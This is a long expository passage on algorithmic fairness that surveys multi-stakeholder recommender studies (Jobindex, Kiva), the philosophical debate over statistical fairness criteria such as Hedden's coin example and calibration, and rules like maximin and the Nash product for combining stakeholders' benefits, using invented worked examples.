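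The comparison favors the new method, because a fraction of 0.2 guarantees a seller only a fifth of what the supplier-fair plan would bring in. A more useful finding is that guarantees to sellers cost far more than guarantees to customers. The cost rose steadily as the sellers' fraction increased, but the customers' fraction cost almost nothing until it was close to 1, because the products customers liked also tended to make money. However, the researchers assigned the products' revenues at random, so these figures don't show what fairness would cost Amazon.

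A real platform also has to learn what people want while it makes recommendations. If the platform rarely shows an item, it gets little evidence about who might buy it, and a poor early estimate can keep the item hidden. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore shows some items at random, less often as its estimates improve. Their upper limit on how far the platform falls short of its guarantees, on average, halves when the number of visits grows eightfold, so early suppliers may wait some time for the treatment they were promised.

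### What people in hiring consider fair

Problem (FAIR) does not specify what each side would accept as a fair outcome. Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers asked people in recruitment about this for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*. They studied Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. Its software compares job adverts with a database of more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to the company's recruiters, who decide whom to contact. The recruiters are the users and the job seekers are the suppliers. The employers pay for the service and depend on the list of suggested candidates, but never see it.

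Kaya and Bogers interviewed 10 recruiters, 16 other Jobindex employees, nine job seekers and representatives of five employers. They drew up two definitions from the answers. Fairness to job seekers means that everyone qualified for a job has the same chance to be seen by recruiters, to be contacted, or to apply, whatever their age, gender or origin. Fairness to employers means that similar jobs have the same chance of attracting qualified candidates, however large or well known the employer is. Nobody offered a definition of fairness to recruiters.

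The interviewees agreed that qualifications should come first but disagreed about what counts as a qualification. One Jobindex sales employee included personality, and another included fit with the employer's culture. A retailer likewise wanted whatever was best for the team. Two job seekers thought personality should not count. Employers admitted to making the mistake of hiring people who resembled their existing staff. No formula for sharing exposure can settle this disagreement, because the definition of a qualification determines who is entitled to equal exposure.

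They also disagreed about how widely to share opportunities. A recruiter, a job seeker and an employer all wanted jobs to reach as many people as possible. Another recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs they had no chance of being interviewed for. Both views make sense when attention is scarce, since wide exposure helps candidates recruiters would otherwise overlook but also produces more hopeless applications.

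Kaya and Bogers then described a list of candidates for a well-paid IT management job with only men near the top. Some interviewees objected, while others thought the men might be better qualified. Only one job seeker fully supported equal quotas, and one employer thought they were sometimes necessary. More interviewees supported comparing the shortlist with the pool of qualified candidates. If five of 25 qualified candidates are women, about one in five of the people contacted should be a woman. This is statistical parity among qualified people, or conditional demographic parity. Kaya and Bogers point out that it can preserve past unfairness if women had fewer chances to gain the qualifications.

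Some conflicts came from the business itself. Jobindex staff said that clients had asked them to avoid people close to retirement, or women who had small children or might soon take maternity leave. A sales manager suspected that recruiters worked harder for famous companies. One recruiter also reported losing concentration at around the twentieth CV, and if recruiters stop reading halfway down, even a fair list won't produce fair exposure.

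Three job seekers wanted something that no ranking can provide: a respectful rejection that explained why they had not got the job.

Interviewees in the same role often disagreed, so the conflict was not simply between job seekers and employers. But 26 of the 40 interviewees worked for Jobindex, whose sales staff had suggested which employers to interview, and seven of the nine job seekers were men. The study is therefore better evidence of which disagreements exist than of how common they are.

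### How Kiva's staff choose between borrowers

Kiva is an American nonprofit whose website lets people lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) treats the lenders as users and the borrowers as suppliers. Kiva has no shareholders, but it has its own aims, which according to *Smiles in Profiles* (2022) are more loans overall and a more equal distribution of money among borrowers.

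Smith, Buhayh and colleagues (2023) interviewed Kiva employees for *The Many Faces of Fairness*. One employee explained that Kiva prefers to list slightly more loans than lenders can fund, so its ranking inevitably affects who goes without funding. Outside the United States, a local lending partner has often paid the borrower already and relies on Kiva's lenders to replace the money. In those cases, poor exposure on the site harms the partner's future borrowers more than the borrower in the listing.

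The employees reasoned about fairness in four ways:

| Basis for judging fairness | Loans that Kiva would promote | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Those likely to do the most good, or those most likely to be repaid | Borrowers, or lenders and Kiva |
| Equal opportunity | Those for people whom lenders usually neglect | Borrowers |
| Borrowers' worthiness | Those that lenders consider most deserving | Lenders |
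| Kiva's duties | Those that its rules favour | Depends on the rule |

These approaches often conflict. Loans that could change a poor borrower's life are often riskier. One employee thought this conflict was exaggerated, since a lender who gets $25 back can lend it again and help somebody else. Lenders' preferences create another conflict. Some won't support beauty salons, and loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia fill more slowly than loans in Africa. Many lenders also prefer women. Women have less access to finance worldwide, but on Kiva men struggle to get funding, so equal opportunity could justify promoting either group.

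*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up workshops with nine Kiva employees. One participant suggested copying farmers' markets that move traders between stalls so that everyone gets a turn in the best places. The same kind of rotation gave the three guest houses equal exposure. Another participant worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans were fair, and suggested letting lenders either choose a loan themselves or leave the choice to Kiva.

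When the researchers asked Kiva employees for the best signs of fairness, the most popular answers included the funding rate of loans that were about to expire or nearly complete, and "lender conversion", Kiva's success in persuading visitors to lend and come back. The employees argued that conversion, which looks like an ordinary business target, matters for fairness because more lenders mean more money for borrowers. But one admitted that Kiva can't attract lenders without giving some loans an advantage over others.

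Like the interviews, the workshops did not include borrowers. The employees knew a lot about them, but someone waiting for a loan might not agree that attracting lenders is a good measure of fairness to borrowers. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues mention other research in which content creators and dating app users helped design the measures that would apply to them, so it is possible to ask suppliers directly.

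### Whether the owner's revenue counts

An owner's wish for more revenue is not in itself a claim about fairness. The booking site earns the most by showing everyone guest house C, but it could hardly defend that to A and B, or to the 80% of visitors whom C doesn't suit. Problem (FAIR) still makes revenue the goal and everyone else's interests limits on it. The owner also chooses those limits, so a platform that set both fractions at 0.05 could claim to guarantee fairness to all its users and suppliers while giving them almost nothing.

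The best reply is that the other parties need the platform to stay in operation. A Kiva employee told Smith and colleagues that the organisation had found limits to how far it could push lenders, because if they left there would be no money for the borrowers it was trying to help. A borrower who would benefit from a stronger push today could accept that reason, so the restraint passes the test of being defensible to the people it disadvantages.

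But the survival argument only justifies the revenue that the platform needs. Suppose the booking site can cover its costs and necessary investment with €550 per 100 visitors. It could show A to 60 visitors, B to 20 and C to 20, and 43 visitors would find a suitable place. The solution to problem (FAIR) earned €580 but suited only 40. The survival argument can't justify the extra €30, because the site doesn't need it to survive. In such a case it would be fairer to set a minimum for revenue instead, and then do as well as possible for users and suppliers.

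This would require outsiders to know how much revenue the platform needs, and owners have an obvious reason to exaggerate. A charitable mission doesn't remove the problem. NextBillion's *What Happened to the Microfinance Organization Kiva?* (2023) describes a long-standing lender who found in August 2021 that Kiva had made borrowers' estimated interest rates harder to see. The case shows how easily an owner can change what users are able to judge for themselves, though one lender's complaint doesn't establish why Kiva made the change or whether it was justified.

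### Giving each party a software agent

Several research groups now propose giving each party its own software agent, often built on a language model. In *Fair Agents*, one agent looks for what the user wants, another tries to get exposure for suppliers, and a third represents outsiders, such as residents of a town with too many tourists. Each agent produces a ranking, and a voting rule combines the rankings. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* applies the same idea to jobs, with agents for candidates, companies and a regulator. If the combined ranking crosses a fairness threshold, the system tries different settings before showing the result. It logs smaller problems so that the regulator's agent can detect when they build up.

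Both are proposals that nobody has yet tested as complete systems. The measured results so far concern parts of the idea, and *Fair Agents* summarises several of them:

- Yashar Deldjoo found that instructing a language model to recommend fairly produced newer items from a wider range of genres but made the recommendations significantly less accurate. Telling the model to act as a fair recommender worked better than adding a request for fairness to the prompt.
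- Banerjee and colleagues built a travel recommender with separate agents for popularity, sustainability and personal taste. The method of combining their suggestions strongly affected how often the system invented things and how stable its results were.
- Uchoa and colleagues compared a language model acting as mediator with a numerical method of combining preferences. The mediator could favour marginalised groups, while the numerical method tended to maximise the total benefit. They tried only one numerical method.

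The results suggest that separate agents don't remove the trade-off between users and suppliers. The agents may make it easier to see, since an auditor could compare each agent's ranking with the final one. But agents that negotiate in ordinary language can copy one another or give too much weight to whichever agent speaks first, so a party could lose influence for reasons unrelated to the strength of its case.

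Someone must also tell each agent what its party wants, and members of the same party may disagree. The job seekers in Kaya and Bogers's study disagreed about quotas, and Kiva's employees disagreed about whether to favour risky loans that might do more good. A single "candidate agent" or "lender agent" would have to represent one side of such a dispute, or average the two, before it negotiated with the others.

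## Arguments for preferring one definition to another

Averaging two views of fairness, as a software agent might have to, makes little sense if one is mistaken. The impossibility theorems prove that some definitions cannot all be satisfied at once, but this is a moral problem only if fairness requires all of them. If it doesn't require one of them, an operator can drop that definition without wronging anyone.

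The choice of definition also has practical consequences. In an example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), a college that followed several popular definitions would admit a class that was both less diverse and less academically prepared than if it had selected for those goals directly. One prominent definition would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability.

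### Hedden's coins

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden makes the best-known case for dropping some definitions. He lists eleven definitions that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness and uses one example to rule out ten.

Each person in a population is given a coin at random and separately assigned at random to room A or room B. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor ignores the rooms, uses the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

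Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Other measures differ:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
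| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a definition, every fair predictor satisfies it. A single fair predictor that violates the definition therefore shows that fairness does not require it.
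2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair. It relies on the one relevant fact about each person and uses that fact in the same way in both rooms.
3. The coin predictor violates all ten definitions other than calibration.

So fairness requires none of the ten. Calibration survives because a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either room.

The gaps here come from differences in predictability, not from unequal base rates. Most coins in room A are fairly easy to predict, while every coin in room B has close to even odds, so a predictor that applies the same rule in both rooms will make more mistakes in room B.

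Hedden's claim covers only predictions, not the decisions people base on them, and only one kind of unfairness, treating individuals worse because of their group. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of such unfairness, and that an operator should sometimes change a fair predictor because its effects are bad. But it may be better to keep the predictor and change something else. If a congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers, the government can keep the charge and cut their income tax. A court could likewise keep a fair risk score and change what it does with people who score highly.

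### Testing the premises

The first premise is sound, but it only defeats the claim that fairness *always* requires a given definition to be met. Fairness might still require equal error rates between races, even if it doesn't require them between rooms. Hedden's second version of the example is more realistic because it predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. Each score matches the borrower's true chance of defaulting, and if a random draw then sends the borrowers to two rooms, the error rates may differ without any unfairness between the rooms. However, the rooms still have no history of oppression.

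*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that different kinds of prediction may have to meet different requirements. The label on a person's coin describes that coin, whereas a credit model judges applicants by how other, similar people behaved. The distinction matters because a borrower refused over strangers' defaults has a complaint that nobody with a labelled coin has. But it doesn't explain why that complaint should be about unequal error rates. If a lender used the same model on borrowers randomly assigned to two rooms, a gap in error rates between the rooms would still seem harmless.

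The random assignment of people to rooms may explain more. Suppose everyone wrongly predicted to get heads loses €100. Three of the ten people who get tails in room A then lose the money, as do four of the ten in room B. The people in room B were unlucky, but before the draw they had the same prospects as everyone else. Race isn't assigned by a draw like this, and the same people may face the higher error rate at the bank, in court and at the welfare office. This is a good reason to worry more about gaps between races, but it doesn't prove that each predictor is unfair, because the complaint is about their combined effect. Similarly, if someone deliberately gave all the near-even coins to room B, the people there could complain about that person, but hardly about a predictor that read the labels correctly.

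In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long objects to false positive rates partly because a group's rate doesn't reveal any one member's risk of being misjudged. A person with a 0.6 coin would get the same prediction in room A as in room B. Likewise, if the invented benefit screen ignores group membership, an honest applicant in group B would get the same result if she were in group A and submitted an identical form. Her own chance of a wrong flag may be well above or below the group's 33.3%. This makes it harder to treat the rate as a personal grievance, although she can still ask why the screen relies on facts that so often count against honest people in her group.

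The philosopher David Gray Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds that Hedden's example does not refute. Hedden counts a prediction as wrong whenever the coin lands the other way, whereas Grant judges a prediction by whether the person qualified for the treatment when the decision was made. A lender wants to know whether an applicant is a good risk, and a good risk may still lose a job and default. In the coin example, a person qualifies if their coin is weighted towards heads. The predictor is correct about this for everyone, so both error rates are zero in both rooms, and the third premise fails.

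The revised definition identifies a plausible kind of unfairness. Some reoffending scores rely on signs of limited economic opportunity, so a low-risk person from a poor background can receive a higher risk score than an equally low-risk person from a rich one. But auditors can't observe a defendant's true risk, only later arrests, so they can't test the revised definition with figures like ProPublica's. The revised definition also still conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

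The benefit screen avoids the problem of measuring risk because each form it checks either contains an error or doesn't. If the records are reliable, the ordinary false positive rate already measures what Grant cares about. Hedden's coin example is therefore a stronger objection to error-rate definitions when the task is to predict crime or default than when it is to find mistakes people have already made.

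### What unequal error rates can reveal

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman agrees that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself, but treats it as a warning. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) illustrates this with a medical test for two imaginary groups of 100 people, the Greens and the Blues. Hellman then reuses the figures for a parole decision:

| Measure | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
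| Predictive value | 75% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 59% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 9% | 58% |

A high-risk label is about equally reliable in both groups, but the tool mostly errs towards detaining Greens and releasing Blues. The false positive rate is about 6.5 times the false negative rate for Greens, but about one seventh of it for Blues. Hellman thinks a difference in this ratio gives us reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

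A difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives can only justify suspicion, because the same threshold can produce different ratios in different groups. For example, the ratio is 3 in Hedden's room A and 1 in room B. An investigator therefore has to find out where the data came from. Hellman's example is *Craig v. Boren*, a 1970s case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but men only at 21. The state defended the law by citing young men's higher arrest rate for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest reckless young men but see that reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

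Hellman and Hedden therefore agree that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. They disagree more about calibration. Hellman argues that calibration bears on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. Hedden replies that some beliefs may be wrong in themselves. In 1995 the black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club when a woman asked him to fetch her coat. There seems to be something wrong with her assumption that he worked there, even apart from her request.

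Hellman's preferred remedy is to make the tool more accurate, which may require using race to decide how much other facts should count. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A model that can't use race might count unstable housing against both. Many developers assume that American law forbids using race in this way, but Hellman argues that the law is less restrictive than they think.

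### Restating the definitions so that they agree

Beigang (2023), in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, tries to keep both sides' definitions by applying them to members of two groups who are alike in relevant respects, a method called matching.

Suppose the benefit screen's applicants fill in either simple or complicated forms. In both groups, 10% of simple forms and 50% of complicated forms contain errors. Group A submits 750 simple forms and 250 complicated ones, and group B submits 250 simple forms and 750 complicated ones, so the base rates are again 20% and 40%. A new screen treats both groups identically, catching 60% of the errors in simple forms and 80% of those in complicated forms, and wrongly flagging 4% of correct simple forms and 40% of correct complicated ones.

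| Measure | All of group A | All of group B | Matched sample of either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Predictive value | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| False positive rate | 9.6% | 26.5% | 16.9% |
| False negative rate | 27.5% | 21.3% | 23.3% |

The matched samples each contain 250 simple forms and 250 complicated ones. Their base rates are the same, so the conflict disappears. Beigang's approach also avoids Hedden's counterexample. No one in room A has the same kind of coin as anyone in room B, so the predictor can't have treated two matching people differently.

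In the example, matching on the type of form removes the conflict entirely because the type of form explains the entire difference in base rates. If it explained only part of the difference, some of the conflict would remain. People can also dispute the choice of what to match on. If people in group B have complicated forms because employers offer them only short, insecure jobs, matching on the type of form hides that disadvantage. An honest applicant in group B could accept that the screen treats her like a similar applicant in group A and still object that it wrongly flags so many applicants with complicated forms.

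*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* uses causal analysis to connect a different pair of definitions, statistical parity and equal predictive value. The result again depends on which differences a decision maker may legitimately act on. These methods can replace a mathematical conflict with a clearer moral one, which the parties still have to resolve.

### Whether fairness requires calibration

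Calibration is the only definition that Hedden's example does not rule out, but this gives it little positive support. Each person in the example has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the label serves as the score. Such scores would be calibrated in any group, but real scores are never that accurate. Hedden also argues that, without calibration, the same score would be evidence of a different risk depending on a person's group.

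In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) conclude that the answer depends on how people use the score. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which roughly means treating people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, when acts of that kind leave the group worse off.

The first case is a film recommender that is calibrated for women but not for men. Watching an enjoyable film is worth 1, watching a disappointing one is worth −1, and skipping a film is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that a viewer will enjoy a film, watching it has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so it is worth watching when *p* is above 0.5. Ann's scores are accurate, so she decides well. Bob also trusts his scores, but they are inaccurate. He watches a film that scores 0.7 even if he has only a 40% chance of enjoying it, for an expected loss of 0.2,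 and skips a film that scores 0.4 even if he has a 70% chance of enjoying it, missing an expected gain of 0.4.

Equal error rates would not necessarily protect men like Bob. Suppose men and women are equally likely to watch films they should have skipped, but the men had about a 10% chance of enjoying those films and the women about 40%. Each mistake then leaves a man worse off by 0.8 and a woman by 0.2. In this case fairness seems to require calibration. The case also answers Hellman's point about belief and action, because Bob acts on what the score leads him to believe.

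In the second case, a judge uses a label of high or low risk to decide whom to parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm only for each prisoner whom the judge detains but who would not have reoffended. If men and women who would not have reoffended are detained at the same rate, neither sex is worse off, even if the label is less reliable for one of them. They conclude that this failure of calibration is not discriminatory.

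That conclusion depends on averaging the harm only over prisoners who would not have reoffended. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging it over all prisoners would call for a different condition, which amounts to equal false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. The example is also a weaker objection to Hedden than it seems, because the judge could start with calibrated scores and use different cutoffs for men and women. The failure would then be in the label, not the scores.

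Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, raises a deeper problem, which is that calibration depends on how we group people. Hu invents a tool whose score of 8 is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex. Averaging Hu's figures over age gives the following chances of the predicted outcome among people who score 8:

| | Black | White | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
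| Women | 70% | 65% | 67.5% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance is 80% if we treat her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we treat her as a woman, and 70% if we consider all three facts. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such figures the reference class problem. Calibrating scores for many overlapping groups, a technique called multicalibration, makes the scores more accurate but doesn't solve the problem. Only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every possible group, because the people a predictor misjudges are themselves a possible group.

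Hu's figures also undermine a more modest defense of calibration, that it at least spares a judge from having to take a person's race into account when reading the score. Learning someone's race changes nothing if the judge knows only the score, but a judge who also knows that the person is a woman should estimate 70% if she is black and 65% if she is white.

Hu doesn't conclude that calibration is worthless, and leaves open other arguments for it. The objection also applies to other group measures. For example, false positive rates could be equal by race and by sex but very unequal between black women and white men. The failures of other measures are therefore not enough reason to prefer calibration. Calibration is a useful check for the groups chosen for testing, but whoever chooses them must justify that choice separately.

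### Choosing a definition by context

If no definition is required everywhere, the right one may depend on what a decision distributes. An abstract in *Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that the choice depends on what we count as the benefit and what could justify an unequal share of it. In the benefit screen, the burden is the investigation, and a real error justifies it. We should therefore compare people whose forms contain errors with each other, and do the same for people whose forms don't, which leads to equalized odds. In the film recommender, the benefit is an enjoyable film, and viewers rely on the score to find one. We should therefore compare people with the same score, which leads to calibration.

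Equality may be the wrong aim. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe ten people who each need five units of medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. If each person received four units, all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people would save eight. Someone must first decide what distribution would be just. Because real systems always depart from that distribution, Hertweck and colleagues think fairness definitions should test whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups. In the medicine example, the test would be whether the two people left without medicine tend to come from the same group.

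#### Two assumptions about data

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) that people who prefer different definitions may be making different assumptions about the data. They distinguished the quality that should determine a decision, such as ability, from the records used to measure it, such as test scores. No one can observe the quality directly, so people must make assumptions about how well the records reflect it.

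- **"What you see is what you get"** means that the records reflect people accurately. A system should then treat people with similar records similarly, which is individual fairness, even if it selects the groups at different rates.
- **"We're all equal"** means that the groups are alike beneath the data, and that recorded differences between them come from bias. A system should then select each group at the same rate, which is statistical parity.

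Equalized odds and calibration don't fit neatly under either heading, but anyone who calculates them from recorded outcomes must trust those outcomes to some extent.

The choice of assumption can reverse the result of an audit. Suppose 200 of the 400 errors that the benefit screen's records show in group B are harmless slips that caseworkers would have ignored in group A. The true base rate is then 20% in both groups. If the screen flags real and spurious errors equally often, only 150 of its 500 flags in group B are correct. Its predictive value there is 30% rather than the 60% the records suggest, and its false positive rate is about 44% rather than 33%. An auditor who trusted the records would find equal predictive values and miss the problem, while one who assumed that the groups were alike would notice it because the screen flags group B twice as often as group A.

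The second auditor would be wrong, though, if group B's forms really did contain more errors, perhaps because they were more complicated.

A difference can also be both real and unjust. Children from badly funded schools may be less prepared for university, in which case their exam results are accurate and the unfairness happened earlier. Neither assumption settles whether the university should make up for that unfairness. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) proposes considering how useful the predicted outcome would be to the people concerned. A university place may help an underprepared student who gets good teaching, whereas a loan that someone can't repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

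Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, suggest another test, which is whether the evidence would still be informative in a society without the injustice. They compare a system that uses past crime data to decide where to send police with one that uses footage from cameras spread evenly across a city. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods. But in a just society, cameras would still show who committed a crime, whereas past crime locations would often predict much less without segregation and underinvestment. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about punishing people based on evidence that fails this test. The law professor Sandra Mayson similarly urges criminal justice officials to respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever possible.

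### Following a selection guide

The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, warns that no single measure suits every situation. Several researchers have therefore published guides to choosing one. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, comes with a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads to a definition:

1. Is the user concerned about whom the system selects, or about its mistakes? Concern about selection leads to equal numbers from each group or to statistical parity.
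2. If the concern is mistakes, is the intervention punitive or assistive?
3. If it is punitive, whose treatment matters most: everyone in each group, the people selected, or the people who did not deserve the intervention?
4. If it is assistive, can the operator help most people in need, or only a small fraction? If it can help most of them, the user again chooses whose treatment matters most.

The invented benefit screen can be used to punish or to assist. In the punitive version, a flag leads to an investigation. In the assistive version, an adviser calls the flagged applicant and helps them correct the form before anyone assesses it. The screen catches three quarters of the errors, so the adviser can reach most people who need help.

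| Use of the flag | Whose treatment matters most | Measure to equalise | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Everyone in the group | False positive share | 10% | 20% |
| Investigation | Flagged applicants | False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| Investigation | Applicants with correct forms | False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Help | Everyone in the group | Missed errors as a share of the group | 5% | 10% |
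| Help | Applicants who get no call | Share of them with errors | 6.7% | 20% |
| Help | Applicants with errors | False negative rate | 25% | 25% |

The tree is useful here because it draws attention to how the flag affects people. A wrong flag matters much less when it leads only to an unnecessary phone call, while a missed error matters more when an applicant loses the chance of help because of it.

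If the city could make only 100 calls, and 60 of them reached someone with an error, following the tree would mean helping the same share of people in need in each group. About 33 calls would go to group A and 67 to group B, so that one in ten people with errors in each group would get help. At this scale, comparing false negative rates would make an uneven split look small. If the city helped 5% of those in need in group A and 12.5% in group B, the rates would be 95% and 87.5%, although people in need in group B would be two and a half times as likely to get help.

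But the measure the tree recommends depends mostly on the user's answers. The head of investigations and an honest applicant in group B would answer the third question differently, and each would end up with the measure they already preferred. The punitive branch also leaves out missed cases, which matter to victims of crime and people who pay for benefits.

People may disagree even about whether an intervention is punitive or assistive. Amsterdam could have described its investigations as help, because it expected them to keep some people out of debt collection. The support that Dienst Toeslagen offered parents could also expose them to scrutiny.

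Moving the argument into earlier questions still has some value, because evidence can settle a few of them. The city can test its records by having officials re-read a sample of forms from both groups without knowing which group each came from. It can also count how many people its advisers can help, and check what happens to people after a flag. The moral arguments can also guide the answers. When a flag leads to an investigation and the records are reliable, honest applicants have a good case for comparing false positive rates, since they bear the harm and their forms were already correct. When people use a score to make decisions for themselves, the case for calibration is stronger. Both arguments are weaker for a prediction about a defendant's future, where nobody can observe the true risk and the score guides someone else's decision, so careful users of the tree can still choose different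 definitions.

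## Rules for combining several definitions

When careful people still favour different definitions of fairness, the city can use them all instead of choosing one. It can score several designs of its benefit screen on every definition, then use a rule to combine each design's scores. The same rules can combine the benefits a design gives to different parties.

Suppose the city scores three designs by how much they help honest applicants, the welfare office, and the residents who pay for the benefit. Each scale runs from 0 (no help) to 10.

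| Design | Honest applicants | Welfare office | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (strict) | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Y (lenient) | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Z (moderate) | 4 | 8 | 8 |

All three designs are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another makes somebody worse off. The city therefore needs a rule for deciding whose loss to accept.

### Five rules

In these formulas, *u*ᵢ is the benefit to party *i*.

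| Rule | Formula | Moral assumption | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | Keep designs with *u*ᵢ ≥ *m*ᵢ for every party | Everyone is owed a certain amount | Y or Z if every minimum is 4 |
| Strict priority | Compare *u*₁, and use *u*₂ only to break ties | Any gain to the first party outweighs any loss to the others | Y if applicants come first, otherwise X |
| Weighted sum | Maximise Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ | One party's gain can make up for another's loss at a fixed rate | X with equal weights |
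| Maximin | Maximise the smallest *u*ᵢ | The worst-off party's benefit is what matters | Y |
| Nash product | Maximise Π(*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ) | Equal percentage gains matter equally | Z if every *d*ᵢ is 0 |

**Minimum standards** may leave several designs or none. A minimum of 5 leaves only Y, and a minimum of 6 rules out all three. Problem (FAIR) sets minimums for suppliers and users, then chooses the option with the most revenue among those that meet them. Minimums for different definitions are also hard to compare. Luo, Nakao and colleagues note that a 5% limit on one measure may not be as strict as a 5% limit on another.

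**Strict priority** suits claims that come before everything else, as Rawls thought basic liberties come before economic gains. For ordinary benefits it is extreme, because a design that gave applicants 5.1 and everyone else nothing would beat Y.

**A weighted sum** gives X 21 points, Z 20 and Y 15.5 when the weights are equal. If the city multiplies only the applicants' points by a weight *w*, X scores highest when *w* is below 2, Z when it is between 2 and 5.5, and Y when it is above 5.5. Some reasonable compromises can never score highest. For example, a fourth design worth 3.5, 8.4 and 8.4 points would be Pareto-optimal, but either X or Z would score higher under any positive weights.

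**Maximin** picks Y because its lowest score is 5, compared with 4 for Z and 3 for X. Choosing Y over Z raises the applicants' score by 1 but lowers the office's by 2.5 and the residents' by 3. Those losses don't affect the choice as long as neither party's score drops below the applicants' score in Z.

**The Nash product**, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the parties' benefits multiplied together. It is 256 for Z, 243 for X and 137.5 for Y. Moving from X to Z raises applicants' benefit by a third and cuts each other party's benefit by a ninth. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) explains that multiplying the benefits discourages outcomes in which one party gets nothing.

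The product comes from bargaining theory, in which *d*ᵢ is party *i*'s fallback, meaning what it would get if the negotiations failed. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the basic condition that at least one feasible outcome must give every party its fallback or more. The product would be highest for X if the office and residents could each get 4 without an agreement, and for Y if only applicants had a fallback, of 3.5. The rule therefore favours parties with good fallbacks, which people applying for welfare usually lack.

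### Comparing one party's benefits with another's

Now suppose the city measures applicants' benefits on a scale from 0 to 30 and keeps the other scales unchanged. Applicants' scores become 9 for X, 15 for Y and 12 for Z, although the designs affect applicants exactly as before.

| Rule | Original scores (X, Y, Z) | Choice | After tripling (X, Y, Z) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 21, 15.5, 20 | X | 27, 25.5, 28 | Z |
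| Maximin | 3, 5, 4 | Y | 9, 5, 8 | X |
| Nash product | 243, 137.5, 256 | Z | 729, 412.5, 768 | Z |

To use a sum, the city must know how much a point for an applicant matters compared with a point for the office, and to use maximin, it must know which party is worse off. It can't determine either from the numbers until someone has decided how to compare the parties' benefits.

The product avoids this problem because tripling one party's scores triples the result for every design. But the ranking still depends on where each scale starts. If the city added 6 points to applicants' original scores for support they already receive, and left their fallback at zero, X would have the highest product instead.

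*Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) argues that every theory of compromise has to compare benefits between people. Even the Nash product does this, because it treats a 10% gain for applicants as equal to a 10% gain for the office. The paper's own method, designed for two parties, scores a policy by how many of the alternatives each party likes less, and then applies maximin. Among the city's three designs, this method picks Z, because every party ranks one design below Z, whereas applicants rank X last and the other two parties rank Y last. Changing the scales used to measure benefits no longer affects the result, but adding or removing alternatives can.

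The comparison is often implicit in software. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) give each stakeholder a reward function running from 0 to 1 and say that this loses no generality. A common way to rescale sets each party's worst available design at 0 and its best at 1. In the city's example, maximin would then choose Z instead of Y, because the two points at stake for applicants would count as much as the four at stake for residents. Weighting them equally may be fair, but the city would need to justify it.

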